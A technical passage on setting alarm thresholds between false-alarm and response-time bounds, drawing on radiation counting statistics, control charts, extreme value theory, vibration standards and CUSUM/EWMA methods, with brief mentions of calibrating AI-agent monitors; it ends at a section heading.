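For *B* = 16, the threshold is 9.3 counts above the blank. If the sample produces more than that, the technician concludes that it is radioactive.

Suppose the sample adds an average of 9.3 counts, the same as the decision threshold. Random variation will put about half of the results below 9.3, so the technician will miss the radioactivity about half the time, even though the threshold limits false alarms to 5%.

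The answer to the second question is the *detection limit*, the true signal that will exceed the decision threshold 95% of the time. Call the decision threshold *C* and the detection limit *D*. A sample at the detection limit adds its own variation, so the variance of the difference becomes *D* + 2*B*. For only 5% of results to fall below *C*, *D* must be 1.645 standard deviations higher:

D = C + 1.645√(D + 2B)

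Moving *C* to the left and squaring both sides gives:

D² − 2CD + C² = 2.71D + 2.71 × 2B

The last term equals *C*², so it cancels the *C*² on the left. Dividing what remains by *D* gives:

D = 2.71 + 2C = 2.71 + 4.65√B

For *B* = 16, the detection limit is 21.3 counts, more than twice the decision threshold.

Laboratories often misuse these numbers by comparing a result with the detection limit to decide whether something is present, which EPA says they should never do. If a sample produces 15 counts more than the blank, it is above the decision threshold of 9.3, and the technician should report a detection. Someone who compared it with the detection limit of 21.3 would wrongly dismiss it. The detection limit describes what the measurement method can do, and laboratories should use it to decide whether the method is suitable.

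#### Low counts and longer background measurements

Currie's simple formula for the decision threshold becomes unreliable when the background count is low. EPA considers it accurate when the blank count is about 100 or more. In an extreme case, where the average background is 0.693 counts, the blank has a 50% chance of registering nothing. When that happens, the formula gives a decision threshold of zero, so any count from the sample looks like a detection. Since a clean sample also has a 50% chance of registering at least one count, this alone causes false alarms 25% of the time.

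One of EPA's alternatives for low counts is 1.35 + 2.33√(*B* + 0.4), where *B* is the measured blank count. For a blank of 16 counts, this formula raises the decision threshold from 9.3 to 10.8. *Revisiting Currie* notes that modern computing makes exact solutions much easier to obtain, so there is less reason to use the approximation when counts are low.

Measuring the background for longer also lowers the detection limit. *Performance Specifications for Instrumentation Systems Designed to Measure Radon Gas in Air* (2015), from the American Association of Radon Scientists and Technologists (AARST), gives a version of Currie's formula for unequal counting times. If the technician counts the blank for five minutes instead of 30 seconds, the detection limit for a 30-second sample falls from 21.3 counts to 16.5. Counting the blank for even longer makes little difference, because almost all of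 the remaining variation comes from the sample's own count.

Continuous monitors can use this approach, since their baselines are usually much longer than any one reading. But they can't normally use a 5% false alarm rate, because at one reading a minute it would produce 72 false alarms a day. If the background is well known at 16 counts and the allowed false alarm rate is 1 in 43,200 readings, or one every 30 days, the alarm must sound only above 35 counts. The true average must then be about 46 counts, nearly three times the background, for a single reading to exceed that level 95% of the time.

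A monitor that takes many readings has more than one chance to detect a steady signal. If the discharge duct stayed at 36.3 units, each reading would have an even chance of triggering the alarm, and the chance that five independent readings would all fail to trigger it is 1 in 32. A puff short enough to affect only one reading would have to reach about 42.9 units for a 95% chance of detection.

#### The ISO standard

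ISO's *Determination of the characteristic limits* (ISO 11929-1, 2025) uses the same two ideas. Its decision threshold is used to decide whether the physical effect is present, and its detection limit is the smallest true value the procedure can detect. A laboratory uses the detection limit to judge whether the procedure suits its purpose. If a regulator needs a laboratory to find anything that adds 15 counts in 30 seconds, the procedure with a detection limit of 21.3 counts isn't good enough, and the laboratory must count for longer or reduce the background.

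The standard covers more kinds of uncertainty than Currie's counting formulas do. It uses Bayesian statistics, which can represent uncertainty as a probability distribution even when it does not come from random variation in repeated measurements. This allows a laboratory to include the uncertainty of a calibration, for example. The 2025 edition is a minor revision of the 2019 one, but it corrects several formulas and the definitions of both limits.

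A measurement above the decision threshold shows that something differs from the background, but not whether the difference is dangerous. For alerts, the decision threshold is a lower bound with a false alarm rate already chosen, and it still has to be compared with the upper bound.

### Signals of unknown shape

Many signals follow neither a normal nor a Poisson distribution. For instance, suspicion scores from an AI monitor may cluster near zero, with a few high values. An engineer can then use the baseline readings directly, without assuming a distribution.

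The simplest method is to set the threshold at a *percentile* of normal readings, a value that a given percentage of them do not exceed. For a 5% false alarm rate, the engineer sorts 100 normal readings and sets the threshold at the fifth highest, with alarms only for readings above it. On average, about 5% of future normal readings will exceed this threshold. But a set of 100 readings may happen to contain too few high ones, and the true false alarm rate has a 44% chance of being above 5%.

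A more cautious method is the *order-statistic bound*, which uses a reading's rank in the sorted baseline to put an upper limit on the false alarm rate with a stated confidence. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) applies it to monitors for AI agents and notes that statisticians developed the underlying method before language models existed.

In its simplest form, the engineer sets the threshold at the highest reading in the baseline. The true false alarm rate will exceed the permitted rate α only if every baseline reading came from below the top α share of the distribution. With *m* independent readings, the chance of this is (1 − α) multiplied by itself *m* times. To keep that chance no higher than δ, the engineer needs:

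m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

For a 5% false alarm rate with 95% confidence, α and δ are both 0.05, and the minimum is 59 normal units. A 0.1% rate with the same confidence requires 2,995. The discharge monitor's budget of 1 in 43,200 requires about 129,400, or about 90 days of minute readings. Correlated readings would require more. As a rough guide, being 95% confident of no more than one false alarm in *n* units takes about 3*n* normal units.

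With exactly 59 units, the threshold depends entirely on the highest reading and tends to be higher than necessary. The false alarm rate would average only 1 in 60, or 1.7%, but a higher threshold means less warning and more misses. With more data, the engineer can set a lower threshold and keep the same guarantee, using the second highest reading with 93 units or the third highest with 124.

The guarantee holds only if the baseline units are independent and future normal units come from the same distribution. Ten readings from one task don't count as ten independent tasks. Gao also shows that ties don't invalidate the bound if the alarm sounds only when a score is strictly above the threshold. This matters for monitors that give whole-number scores, where many normal units may share the highest value. If the alarm also sounded at that value, all of those units would be false alarms.

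If there are too few units, no finite threshold can guarantee the required false alarm rate at the required confidence. One of Gao's tests on AI agents had 23 independent normal cases, but guaranteeing even a 10% false alarm rate at 95% confidence takes 29. When there are too few, the engineer can collect more data, accept a higher false alarm rate or lower confidence, or make an assumption about the shape of the tail.

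### What extreme value theory adds

Some allowed false-alarm rates are too low for any practical baseline. *Peaks Over Threshold Method for Structural Health Monitoring Detector Design* gives the example of sensors that detect aircraft damage. Airlines want a false-alarm probability of around one in a billion, and the order-statistic method would need about three billion independent normal measurements to achieve that.

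*Extreme value theory* estimates how often readings will be more extreme than any in the baseline. For a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which readings exceed a sufficiently high level approximately follow one family of curves, called the generalized Pareto distribution. The engineer can therefore model the tail without knowing the shape of the rest of the distribution.

In the peaks-over-threshold method, the engineer first chooses a high level within the baseline, such as the value that 1% of readings exceed, and then fits a curve to the excesses, the amounts by which readings exceed that level. The level is used only to fit the curve and is not the alert threshold. The curve has a *scale*, which describes how large the excesses usually are, and a *shape*, which describes how quickly the tail decays. Extending the curve to the required tail probability gives the alert threshold.

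Suppose the discharge monitor's normal readings have a longer tail than a normal distribution, with 1% of them above 30 units by an average of 1.5 units. If the shape is zero, the excesses follow an exponential curve, and the threshold for one false alarm in 43,200 readings is:

30 + 1.5 × ln(0.01 × 43,200) = 39.1

The logarithm appears because each further reduction in the tail probability by a given factor requires the same increase in the threshold.

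The result depends strongly on the shape. If the average excess is still 1.5 units but the shape is −0.1, the tail ends at a finite value and the threshold becomes 37.5. If the shape is 0.1, the tail is heavier and the threshold becomes 41.3. With 100 independent excesses, the standard error of the estimated shape is about 0.1, so the data could not reliably distinguish these cases. Of the three thresholds, only 37.5 is below the discharge monitor's upper bound of 39, so the engineer would not know whether a usable range existed.

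For a false alarm probability of one in a billion, the curve has to extend much further beyond the data, so the uncertainty is greater. *Parameter estimation of the generalized extreme value distribution for structural health monitoring* warns that a poor model of the tail can cause a monitor to misclassify a structure's condition. An engineer should therefore calculate a range of thresholds from the uncertainty in the fit, and try several starting levels to see whether the threshold changes. A starting level that is too low includes readings to which the theory does not apply, while one that is too high leaves too few readings to fit.

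Extreme value theory also assumes that the same process produces both the moderately high readings and the most extreme ones. If the duct's ordinary peaks come from changes in airflow and its highest ones from the quarterly cleaning, a curve fitted to a month without a cleaning can't reliably predict readings during one. The method can estimate readings higher than any in a good baseline, but only under conditions that the baseline covered.

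## Choosing a point between the two bounds

With its second filter, the discharge monitor can have an alert threshold anywhere from 36.3 to 39 units. Every value in that range keeps false alarms to one a month and leaves the operator the 15 minutes that a response takes, but the values are not equally good:

| Threshold | False alarms expected in 30 days | Minutes to spare | Chance that the alert for a torn filter comes too late |
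|---|---|---|---|
| 36.3 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.08% |
| 37 | 0.46 | 2 | 0.3% |
| 38 | 0.15 | 1 | 1.3% |
| 39 | 0.04 | 0 | 4.1% |

The last column allows for random variation in the readings as they climb. One of the 15 minutes is the wait for a reading, so the operator needs 14 minutes after the alert. The alert is in time if at least one reading has exceeded the threshold by the time the average reaches 40. Occasionally every reading up to then falls short by chance. (The figures assume that the standard deviation stays at 4 and that a reading arrives as the average passes each whole number.)

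Both ends of the range are risky because neither bound is exact. If the true standard deviation were 4.3 instead of 4, a threshold of 36.3 would cause about three false alarms a month. A threshold of 39 could lead to a permit breach if the response took 16 minutes. A threshold of 37.5 would stay within the false-alarm budget even with a standard deviation of 4.3, and it would leave an extra minute and a half for a slow response.

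Choosing a threshold between the two bounds is a matter of judgement. More formal methods set both error rates, set one and minimise the other, or minimise the expected cost. Many industries use a rule of thumb instead.

### Fixing both error rates

R. A. Freund published an article in 1957 on acceptance control charts, which are for processes whose average can shift slightly without causing harm. The current international standard for these charts is ISO's *Control charts* (2020). The engineer first sets an *acceptable process level*, at which a process should almost always pass, and a *rejectable process level*, at which it should almost never pass. The risk of rejecting a process at the acceptable level is α, and the risk of accepting one at the rejectable level is β. The indifference zone lies between these levels, where the product is still usable but adjusting the process would be worthwhile.

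An inspector takes *n* readings, averages them and compares the average with an action limit. If single readings have a standard deviation of σ, the average of *n* independent readings has a standard deviation of σ/√n. With *A* for the acceptable level and *R* for the rejectable level, the engineer can derive the limit from either side:

limit = A + z_α × σ/√n

limit = R − z_β × σ/√n

Here z_α is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed value exceeds with probability α, and z_β is the same for β. The two limits coincide when:

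n = ((z_α + z_β) × σ / (R − A))²

If the two risks are equal, the limit is halfway between the levels. Halving the width of the indifference zone quadruples the number of readings required.

For the discharge monitor, the acceptable level is 20 with a risk of 1 in 43,200, so z_α is 4.07. Suppose the engineer also wants a 95% chance of an alert whenever the average reading is 39, so z_β is 1.645. With single readings, the limit must be at least 36.3 by the first formula and at most 32.4 by the second, so no limit satisfies both. The two formulas give the same limit at a sample size of 1.45, which rounds up to 2. An average of two readings works with any limit from about 31.5 to 34.3, although averaging delays the alert by half a minute when the signal is climbing. This requirement is stricter than the one in the table because a single sample has to reveal the fault, while a torn filter produces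 several high readings as the signal climbs.

Any two of these four elements determine the other two: the acceptable level with its risk, the rejectable level with its risk, the limit, and the sample size. ISO now says that engineers should in practice define the acceptable level first. ISO's older *Acceptance control charts* (1993) also allowed them to start from the rejectable level and a convenient sample size. Starting from the rejectable level seems better suited to a safety alarm, since an analysis of harm usually determines that level.

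NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* explains that engineers calculate the limits of an acceptance control chart from the specification limits and the standard deviation. Holmes and Mergen, in *Building an Acceptance Chart*, give an example with specification limits of 40 and 60, a standard deviation of 1 and samples of nine. They choose 58 as the highest acceptable average, because about 2.5% of the items would then be above 60. The average of nine items has a standard deviation of one third, and adding two of these to 58 gives an acceptance limit of 58.67. An ordinary control chart centred on 50 would have its upper limit at 51, so it would signal a problem long before the process produced many bad items.

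Holmes and Mergen fix only the risk of rejecting an acceptable process in this example, which leaves a large risk of accepting an unacceptable one. A process averaging 58.67 would produce about 9% bad items, yet half its samples would pass. To reject such a process about 97.5% of the time, the inspector would need samples of 36 and a limit of 58.33. Major (2015) points out in *Acceptance Control Charts* that designers of ordinary control charts also do not set the probability of missing a change. A reading inside the limits therefore gives no reason to reject the process, but it does not show that the process is acceptable.

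Acceptance control charts also require the variation within each sample to be stable and small compared with the distance between the specification limits.

### Specifying a portal monitor

A buyer who wants a monitor with two fixed error rates must also fix the conditions under which it has to achieve them. Radiation portal monitors, which scan vehicles as they pass between two pillars, are a good example. *Operational Guidelines for Use of Radiation Portal Monitors in Nuclear Facilities* gives a hypothetical specification with these requirements:

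- The source is a 1 kg sphere of uranium metal, enriched to 90% uranium-235, in the centre of a pickup truck's bed.
- The truck moves at 8 km/h between pillars at least 4.2 metres apart.
- The background radiation is at least 150 nanosieverts per hour.
- The monitor raises an alarm on at least 50% of passes.
- It raises fewer than one false alarm in 1,000 empty passes, which testers simulate by blocking the vehicle sensors for four seconds at a time.

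Leaving out any of these would make the detection rate almost meaningless. To see why, suppose the background produces an average of 1,000 counts while the truck passes and the uranium adds 100. The background's standard deviation is √1,000, or 31.6 counts. Keeping false alarms to 1 in 1,000 takes a threshold 3.09 standard deviations above the background, which is about 98 extra counts. The uranium then triggers an alarm a little over half the time. Changing one condition, and recalculating the threshold where necessary, gives very different results:

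| Condition | Detection rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 53% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Truck moves at 16 km/h | 21% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Background is twice as high | 20% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Threshold is only 2 standard deviations above background | 87% | 1 in 44 |

A faster truck spends less time between the pillars, so the detector collects fewer counts from the uranium. A higher background varies more, so the threshold has to be higher. A seller could truthfully advertise the 87% without mentioning the false alarm rate, or could test the monitor where there is little background radiation. The minimum background and spacing in the specification prevent the seller from choosing easier conditions.

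The usual threshold of three standard deviations would not meet this specification, because its false alarm rate is 1 in 741, according to the guidelines. Empty passes also reveal only the alarms caused by random variation, not those caused by naturally radioactive cargo.

Specifications for air monitors can have similar gaps. *Minimum detectable activity and false alarm rate relationships* cites a 1994 US manual that recommends monitors be able to measure a certain concentration of radioactivity, averaged over eight hours, under laboratory conditions. A worker who breathed that concentration for a 2,000-hour working year would take in the annual limit. The recommendation covers sensitivity in a laboratory but not how to set the alarm in a room with radon.

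### Maximising detection within a false-alarm budget

Sometimes the maximum false-alarm rate is the only firm number, because a fixed number of people must deal with the alerts. The engineer can then allow false alarms up to that maximum and choose the rule that detects the most true events. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that the best rule depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of a reading during a true event divided by its probability in normal operation. The engineer should raise alerts on the readings with the highest ratios, then include readings with lower ratios until the false-alarm rate reaches the maximum.

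Adding a reading to the list that triggers an alert raises the false-alarm rate in proportion to how often that reading occurs in normal operation. It also raises the detection rate in proportion to how often the reading occurs during a true event. To detect the most events within a fixed false-alarm limit, the list should start with the readings that are most frequent during true events relative to normal operation.

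When higher readings always have higher ratios, the best rule is a threshold at the lower bound, which is 36.3 for the discharge monitor. But a higher reading is not always stronger evidence of a fault. Suppose a failing sensor gave readings averaging 25 with a standard deviation of only 1. A reading of 25 would be almost nine times as probable from the failing sensor as from a healthy one, while a reading of 32 would almost certainly be normal variation. An alert for this fault should trigger on readings in a band around 25.

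Neyman and Pearson's method places no value on reducing false alarms further once they are within the budget. Raising the threshold from 36.3 to 37 would more than halve the false alarms, and the chance of a late alert would still be only about 1 in 350. Since torn filters are rare, most plant managers would probably accept that. *A.1 General guidance*, which explains the reasoning behind a medical alarm standard, also gives a practical reason to stay away from the lower bound. People disable alarms mainly because too many are false or unhelpful, and nuisance alarms commonly occur when someone sets the limit too close to an acceptable value.

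The likelihood ratio can also reduce the number of readings needed. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether the duct's average has risen from 20 to 24, with a 5% risk of each error. Freund's approach takes 11 readings. Major describes an alternative by the statistician Abraham Wald, in which the engineer multiplies the likelihood ratios of successive readings. The engineer concludes that the average has risen if the product exceeds (1 − β)/α, which is 19 here, and that it has not if the product falls below β/(1 − α), or 1/19. Otherwise the engineer takes another reading. When the duct's average has risen, this takes a mean of six or seven readings, though an unlucky sequence can take more than 11.

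### Minimising the expected cost

An engineer who can put a cost on each kind of error can find a threshold without a false-alarm budget. Let π be the base rate of true events, C_false the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss. For a reading *x*, let f₀(x) be its probability in normal operation and f₁(x) its probability during a true event.

If the monitor raises an alert at *x*, false alarms at that reading contribute (1 − π) × f₀(x) × C_false to the average cost. If it stays silent, misses contribute π × f₁(x) × C_miss. An alert is the cheaper choice when the second amount is larger, which means when:

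f₁(x) / f₀(x) > (1 − π) × C_false / (π × C_miss)

The left side is the likelihood ratio, and the right side is the cutoff, which falls as misses become more harmful and rises as true events become rarer. Rarity matters a great deal for AI monitors because true events may be a tiny share of the traffic.

Suppose that about once a month a puff of dust adds 16 units to a single reading of the discharge monitor, so π is 1 in 43,200. Readings with a puff average 36, and the standard deviation is 4 with or without one. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation, the likelihood ratio is:

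exp((36 − 20) × (x − 28) / 4²) = exp(x − 28)

The 28 is the midpoint between the two averages. The best threshold is therefore 28 plus the natural logarithm of the cutoff:

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Likelihood-ratio cutoff | Best threshold | False alarms in 30 days | Puffs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43,199 | 38.7 | 0.07 | 75% |
| 10 | 4,320 | 36.4 | 0.9 | 54% |
| 1,000 | 43 | 31.8 | 71 | 14% |

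The first two thresholds are within the usable range. The third is well below the lower bound and would cause 71 times as many false alarms as the operators can tolerate. The formula sets it so low because it assigns the same cost to every false alarm, but operators who receive 71 a month start responding more slowly to all of them. The engineer should keep the threshold within the usable range even if the cost calculation favours a value outside it. But a result this far below the range suggests that the plant would gain from more staff or a better monitor.

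Costs are also hard to estimate. In this example, a tenfold error in either the base rate or the cost of a miss moves the threshold by 2.3 units, and the usable range is only 2.7 units wide. It may be more useful to work backwards from a proposed threshold to the relative costs it implies. A threshold of 37 would be right if missing a puff were about five times as bad as a false alarm. A threshold of 39 would be right only if a miss were less serious than a false alarm, which few managers would accept for a breach of a permit.

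### Alert and action levels

A monitor can prompt more than one kind of response. If a false alarm at one level makes an operator glance at a gauge, and a false alarm at another level stops production, the cost formula gives a different threshold for each level.

Factories that make sterile medicines use this kind of scheme in their clean rooms. Annex 1 of the European Union's guide to good manufacturing practice requires an investigation and corrective action when a result exceeds the *action limit*, but only follow-up when it exceeds just the lower *alert level*. For the air in a Grade B room, which surrounds the area where staff fill sterile containers, the action limit can be at most 10 colony-forming units (microbes that grow into visible colonies) per cubic metre.

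Suppose normal samples average one colony, the counts follow a Poisson distribution, and the manufacturer sets the alert level at 3. About 1.9% of normal samples exceed 3, so daily sampling produces a false alert roughly every 53 days. Almost no normal sample exceeds the action limit of 10. Now suppose a leaking seal raises the average to four colonies. Each sample has a 57% chance of exceeding the alert level, so staff would probably find out within two days. The chance of exceeding the action limit is only 0.3% per sample, so without the alert level the leak could continue for about a year.

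The discharge duct could also have a second, lower alert level. At 33 units, the operator might check the pressure gauge on the filter, and at 37.5 begin the full response. The lower level would cause about 25 false alerts a month but would give four and a half minutes' more warning of a torn filter. This works only if the check is quick, because a full investigation of every alert at 33 would put the control room far over its budget.

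### Rules of thumb for vibration alarms

Fans, motors and compressors tend to vibrate more as they wear or go out of balance. The international standard for most industrial machines above 15 kilowatts, ISO 20816-3, divides vibration into four zones. Zone A is typical of a new machine, zone B is acceptable for long-term running, zone C is acceptable only for a limited time, and vibration in zone D can cause damage. Vibrationdata's *Machinery Vibration Monitoring* gives the standard's rule for alarms:

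alarm = baseline + 0.25 × upper limit of zone B

The baseline is the machine's own steady vibration level. The alarm should not normally exceed 1.25 times the upper limit of zone B. This cap affects only machines whose baseline is already above zone B.

Take a 500-kilowatt fan on a rigid foundation. The standard covers fans of this size, according to the identical Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Mechanical Vibration* (2024). Zone B ends at a vibration velocity of 4.5 millimetres per second and zone C at 7.1. Beckhoff's *Vibration assessment* lists the same boundaries from the standard's 2009 predecessor. If the fan normally vibrates at 1.8, the alarm is:

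1.8 + 0.25 × 4.5 = 2.9 millimetres per second

The automatic trip depends on the machine's strength, not its baseline. It should be no higher than 1.25 × 7.1, or 8.9.

A new machine has no baseline, so for large steam turbines and generators, ISO (2009) recommended setting the first alarm at the upper limit of zone B. The same approach would put the fan's first alarm at 4.5. The engineer would lower it to 2.9 once the fan had run long enough to give a baseline, and recalculate it after every overhaul. If rebalancing reduced the fan's normal vibration to 1.0, the alarm should drop to 2.1, because an alarm left at 2.9 would not go off until the vibration had almost tripled.

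The vibration rule is better than three standard deviations or 80% of the limit because it uses both the baseline and a limit, but it doesn't account for the baseline's spread. The fan's alarm is 1.1 above normal. If the readings have a standard deviation of 0.2, false alarms will be extremely rare. If the standard deviation is 0.5, about 1.2% of normal readings will exceed the alarm, or 18 a day at one reading a minute.

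The rule also leaves out response time, which is usually harmless when the fault is wear. If a worn bearing increased the vibration by 0.1 a week, the engineer would have 42 weeks between the alarm and zone D. But a broken fan blade could raise the vibration to zone D in seconds, and only the trip could help. The Bureau of Indian Standards' text describes the numerical values as guidelines based on worldwide experience with machines, and warns that they may not suit a machine with particular features.

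### Alarm limits that ignore operating history

Alarm limits in process plants often have no connection to the baseline. *The Role of Process History in Reducing False Alarms* (Mahoney, Koltsova and Brooks, 2016), published by the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), argues that review teams consider design limits and the consequences of a deviation but rarely consider how the plant actually runs. It recommends checking alarm limits against a year or more of normal operating data.

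In one process unit, at least four variables were in alarm for an entire year. One temperature never fell below its high limit of −25 because the designers had intended the alarm for a heat-recovery method that the plant used only briefly, during commissioning. An alarm that is always on cannot warn anyone. It also adds to the list of active alarms, and operators tend to ignore a list with dozens of permanent entries.

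Other limits were so far from normal operation that they might never cause an alarm. Mahoney and colleagues say these often make up 10–30% of a plant's alarm limits. They favour moving most of them to the lower bound, the edge of normal operation, which gives operators the most time and the widest choice of responses. They make an exception where an earlier alarm would lead to no action, as with a filter that workers change at every shutdown anyway.

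Operating history can also mislead. When the data conflict with a limit, someone has to find out whether the limit or the plant is wrong. One temperature in a reactor's bypass pipe was in alarm almost all the time, and operators had ignored it for years. Moving the limit to fit the data would have silenced the alarm, but the limit was correct. It was there partly to keep chemicals from condensing when the bypass opened, and the review uncovered a serious maintenance problem.

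The paper's evidence consists of individual cases. The paper promotes its authors' own method of plotting the data and gives no figures for alarms or incidents before and after a review. The cases show convincingly that limits set from consequences alone can fail, but they don't show how much a typical plant would gain from using its history.

Two of the examples have no good threshold. In one, two coolers each have a fan and an outlet temperature alarm to detect when the fan stops. The outlet of a cooler with a stopped fan can be colder on a cool day than that of a working cooler on a hot day. Engineers had set one alarm just above the highest normal temperature, so it missed fan stoppages in cool weather. They had set the other below the lowest temperature with a stopped fan, so it sounded frequently in normal operation.

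The other example, from Mahoney and colleagues, is a signal that can normally move by 6% of its range in a minute, with operators who need ten minutes to respond. A real fault usually moves a signal faster than normal operation does, so the normal rate, taken from past data, gives a minimum for *r* in the formula for the upper bound. A high alarm would therefore have to be at least 60% of the range below the high trip, and a low alarm at least 60% above the low trip. Even with the trips at the two ends of the range, the high alarm would be at 40% and the low alarm at 60%, so at least one would always be sounding.

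## What to do when no threshold satisfies both bounds

Suppose gusty winter weather makes the discharge monitor's readings less steady. They still average 20 units, but the standard deviation rises from 4 to 6. If we still allow one false alarm every 30 days, the lower bound becomes 20 + 4.07 × 6 = 44.4. The permit and the operator's response haven't changed, so the upper bound is still 39, and no threshold satisfies both bounds.

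A threshold of 39 would now cause about 33 false alarms in 30 days. The control room could perhaps tolerate that for one winter if each alarm took only a minute to check. A threshold of 44.4 would stay within the false-alarm budget but could let the discharge reach about 65 before the correction took effect, which would breach the permit. To get a usable range back, the engineer has to process the readings differently or change something in the plant.

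### Averaging several readings

The simplest remedy is to compare an average of several readings with the threshold. If the readings are independent, the average of four has a standard deviation of 6/√4 = 3. A monitor that averages each block of four minutes produces 10,800 averages in 30 days, so each is allowed a 1 in 10,800 chance of exceeding the threshold. That puts the lower bound 3.74 standard deviations above normal, at 31.2.

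Averaging also delays the alert. A four-minute average lags a steady climb by a minute and a half, and the monitor completes a new average only every four minutes. The alert can come up to 5.5 minutes after the discharge crosses the threshold, compared with 1 minute for single readings. This increases the response time from 15 minutes to 19.5 and lowers the upper bound to 34.5. Thresholds from 31.2 to 34.5 now satisfy both bounds.

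Longer blocks eventually cost more than they gain:

| Minutes in each average | Lower bound, independent readings | Lower bound, correlation of 0.8 | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.4 | 44.4 | 39 |
| 2 | 36.6 | 42.3 | 37.5 |
| 4 | 31.2 | 39.7 | 34.5 |
| 10 | 26.6 | 35.5 | 25.5 |

The third column shows what happens when each reading resembles the one before. Suppose readings one minute apart have a correlation of 0.8, and the correlation falls to 0.64 at two minutes and 0.51 at three. The variance of a four-minute average is then:

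(6² / 16) × [4 + 2 × (3 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.64 + 0.51)] = 27.9

The standard deviation is the square root of this, or about 5.3, so averaging has reduced it very little. Halving the original standard deviation would take blocks of 31 minutes. This could delay the alert by up to 46 minutes, and by then the discharge would be far over the limit.

Engineers should therefore measure the correlation in the baseline before relying on an average. Strong correlation is common in plants with automatic controls. *Delay-Timer Alarm Design for Uncertain Chemical Systems* notes that feedback control introduces strong correlations even where there were none before.

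Averaging can also hide short events. A puff of dust that adds 16 units to a single reading adds only 4 to a four-minute average. The same problem arises when radiation portal monitors scan passing trucks. *Overview of Portal Monitoring at Border Crossings* (Geelhood, Ely and colleagues, 2003) explains that averaging for longer than the source is in front of the detector dilutes its signal with background, while averaging for less time wastes some of the signal.

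### Requiring several high readings in a row

A persistence rule is an on-delay counted in readings, which requires several consecutive readings to exceed the threshold. If the discharge monitor requires three in a row, each reading is allowed about a 2.9% chance of exceeding the threshold, so the lower bound falls to 31.4. The rule adds two minutes to the response time, which makes the upper bound 37.

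This range is wider than the one for four-minute averages, but the upper bound assumes that every reading stays high once the discharge has crossed the threshold. A single low reading restarts the count. If the discharge settled exactly at the threshold, each reading would have an even chance of exceeding it, and getting three high readings in a row would take 14 minutes on average. With each method's threshold set at its lower bound, the alert for a torn filter would come too late about 5% of the time under the persistence rule and about 1% of the time with four-minute averages. The persistence rule does worse because it ignores how far each reading is above or below the threshold.

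Adnan, Izadi and Chen, in *Computing Detection Delays in Industrial Alarm Systems*, calculated the trade-off between false alarms and detection delay for simulated data in which normal and faulty readings overlap heavily. They kept the threshold fixed and required the same number of consecutive readings to raise the alarm as to clear it. Going from one reading to four cut the share of normal time spent in alarm from 25% to 2.6%, but increased the average detection delay from 0.2 readings to 5. Four was the only number that met all their requirements for false alarms, misses and delay. If no number does, they recommend relaxing the requirements, which is hard to do when one of them comes from a permit.

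The calculations assume independent readings, and correlation weakens persistence rules as much as it weakens averaging. With a correlation of 0.8 between successive readings, a normal reading above 31.4 has about a 44% chance of being followed by another, compared with 2.9% if readings were independent, so three in a row would be common.

An on-delay is suitable only when a brief crossing needs no action. Emerson, a maker of control systems, gives the example of a pump whose flow surges every time it starts. An on-delay as long as the surge prevents a pointless alarm. Where every crossing needs action, Emerson recommends an *off-delay*, which sounds the alarm at once but keeps it on for a while after the signal drops, so it does not keep repeating.

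A *deadband* also prevents repeated alarms. The alarm might start at 39 units and clear only below 33. Without a deadband, a discharge hovering around 39 could set off the alarm a dozen times in an hour. But neither a deadband nor an off-delay lowers the chance that the first alarm is false, so neither makes it possible to satisfy both bounds.

ISA's *Basic Alarm Design* (2024) has engineers choose deadbands and delays after the setpoint. This order works when the usable range is wide. When the range is narrow or empty, engineers have to choose the delay and the threshold together, because an on-delay moves both bounds.

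### Adding up small deviations

A *cumulative-sum* (CUSUM) chart keeps the information that a persistence rule throws away. It maintains a running total, *S*, and updates it with each reading *x*:

new S = max(0, old S + x − μ − k)

Here μ is the normal average and *k* is an allowance that pulls the total back towards zero in normal operation. The monitor raises an alert when *S* exceeds a chosen value, *h*. In general, *k* is half the shift that the engineer wants to detect quickly. According to SigmaXL, a statistics-software vendor, it is typically half a standard deviation, which suits a shift of one standard deviation.

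For the discharge monitor, an engineer who wants to detect a rise of 12 units would set *k* at 6. Each reading then adds its excess over 26 to the total, or subtracts its shortfall. With *h* at 28 and independent readings, there would be about one false alarm every five weeks. The following readings might come from a torn filter:

| True average | Reading | Reading minus 26 | S |
|---|---|---|---|
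| 26 | 22 | −4 | 0 |
| 27 | 31 | 5 | 5 |
| 28 | 25 | −1 | 4 |
| 29 | 34 | 8 | 12 |
| 30 | 29 | 3 | 15 |
| 31 | 36 | 10 | 25 |
| 32 | 33 | 7 | 32 |

No single reading exceeds 36, so a threshold of 39 would not have raised an alert yet. The CUSUM raises one at the last reading, when the average is 32. The operator can respond in time if the alert comes before the average reaches 40, so there are eight minutes to spare. Fewer than one torn filter in 1,000 would cause a late alert.

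Engineers compare such charts by their *average run length*, the average number of readings before an alert. An ordinary control chart with limits three standard deviations either side of the mean has an average run length of 370 readings in normal operation, according to SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*. The software company SAS describes choosing *h* and *k* so that the run length is long in normal operation and short after a shift.

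The difference is greatest for small, lasting changes. If the discharge rose from 20 to 26 units and stayed there, checking single readings against a threshold of 44.4 would take about 15.5 hours to produce an alert, while the CUSUM would take about 34 minutes.

Testing single readings detects a short, large event more reliably than a CUSUM does. A puff that raised the average for one reading to 50 would push that reading above 44.4 about 82% of the time, but would trigger the CUSUM only about 30% of the time. An engineer who needs to detect both kinds of event can run both tests and divide the allowed false-alarm rate between them. A CUSUM also starts from zero after a restart, when a fault may already be present. JMP's *Statistical Details for CUSUM Control Charts* describes an option that starts the total partway to *h*, which detects such faults sooner and has little effect on the run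 length in normal operation.

An *exponentially weighted moving average* (EWMA) is simpler. Each new value is a fraction λ of the latest reading plus (1 − λ) of the previous average, so older readings count for less. With λ at 0.4 and independent readings, the standard deviation is 3 and the average lags a steady climb by a minute and a half, the same as for the average of four readings. But the EWMA updates every minute instead of every four, which raises the upper bound from 34.5 to 37.5. The lower bound is about 32.2. A rolling four-minute average, recalculated every minute, would have almost the same advantage.

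Neither chart solves the correlation problem. With a correlation of 0.8, the EWMA's lower bound would be 40.6, above its upper bound, and the CUSUM would trigger alarms many times a day. *How to reduce alarm chatter*, in the trade magazine Control Global, also warns that filtering can hide an alarm when the signal is near the setpoint.

### Removing variation with a known cause

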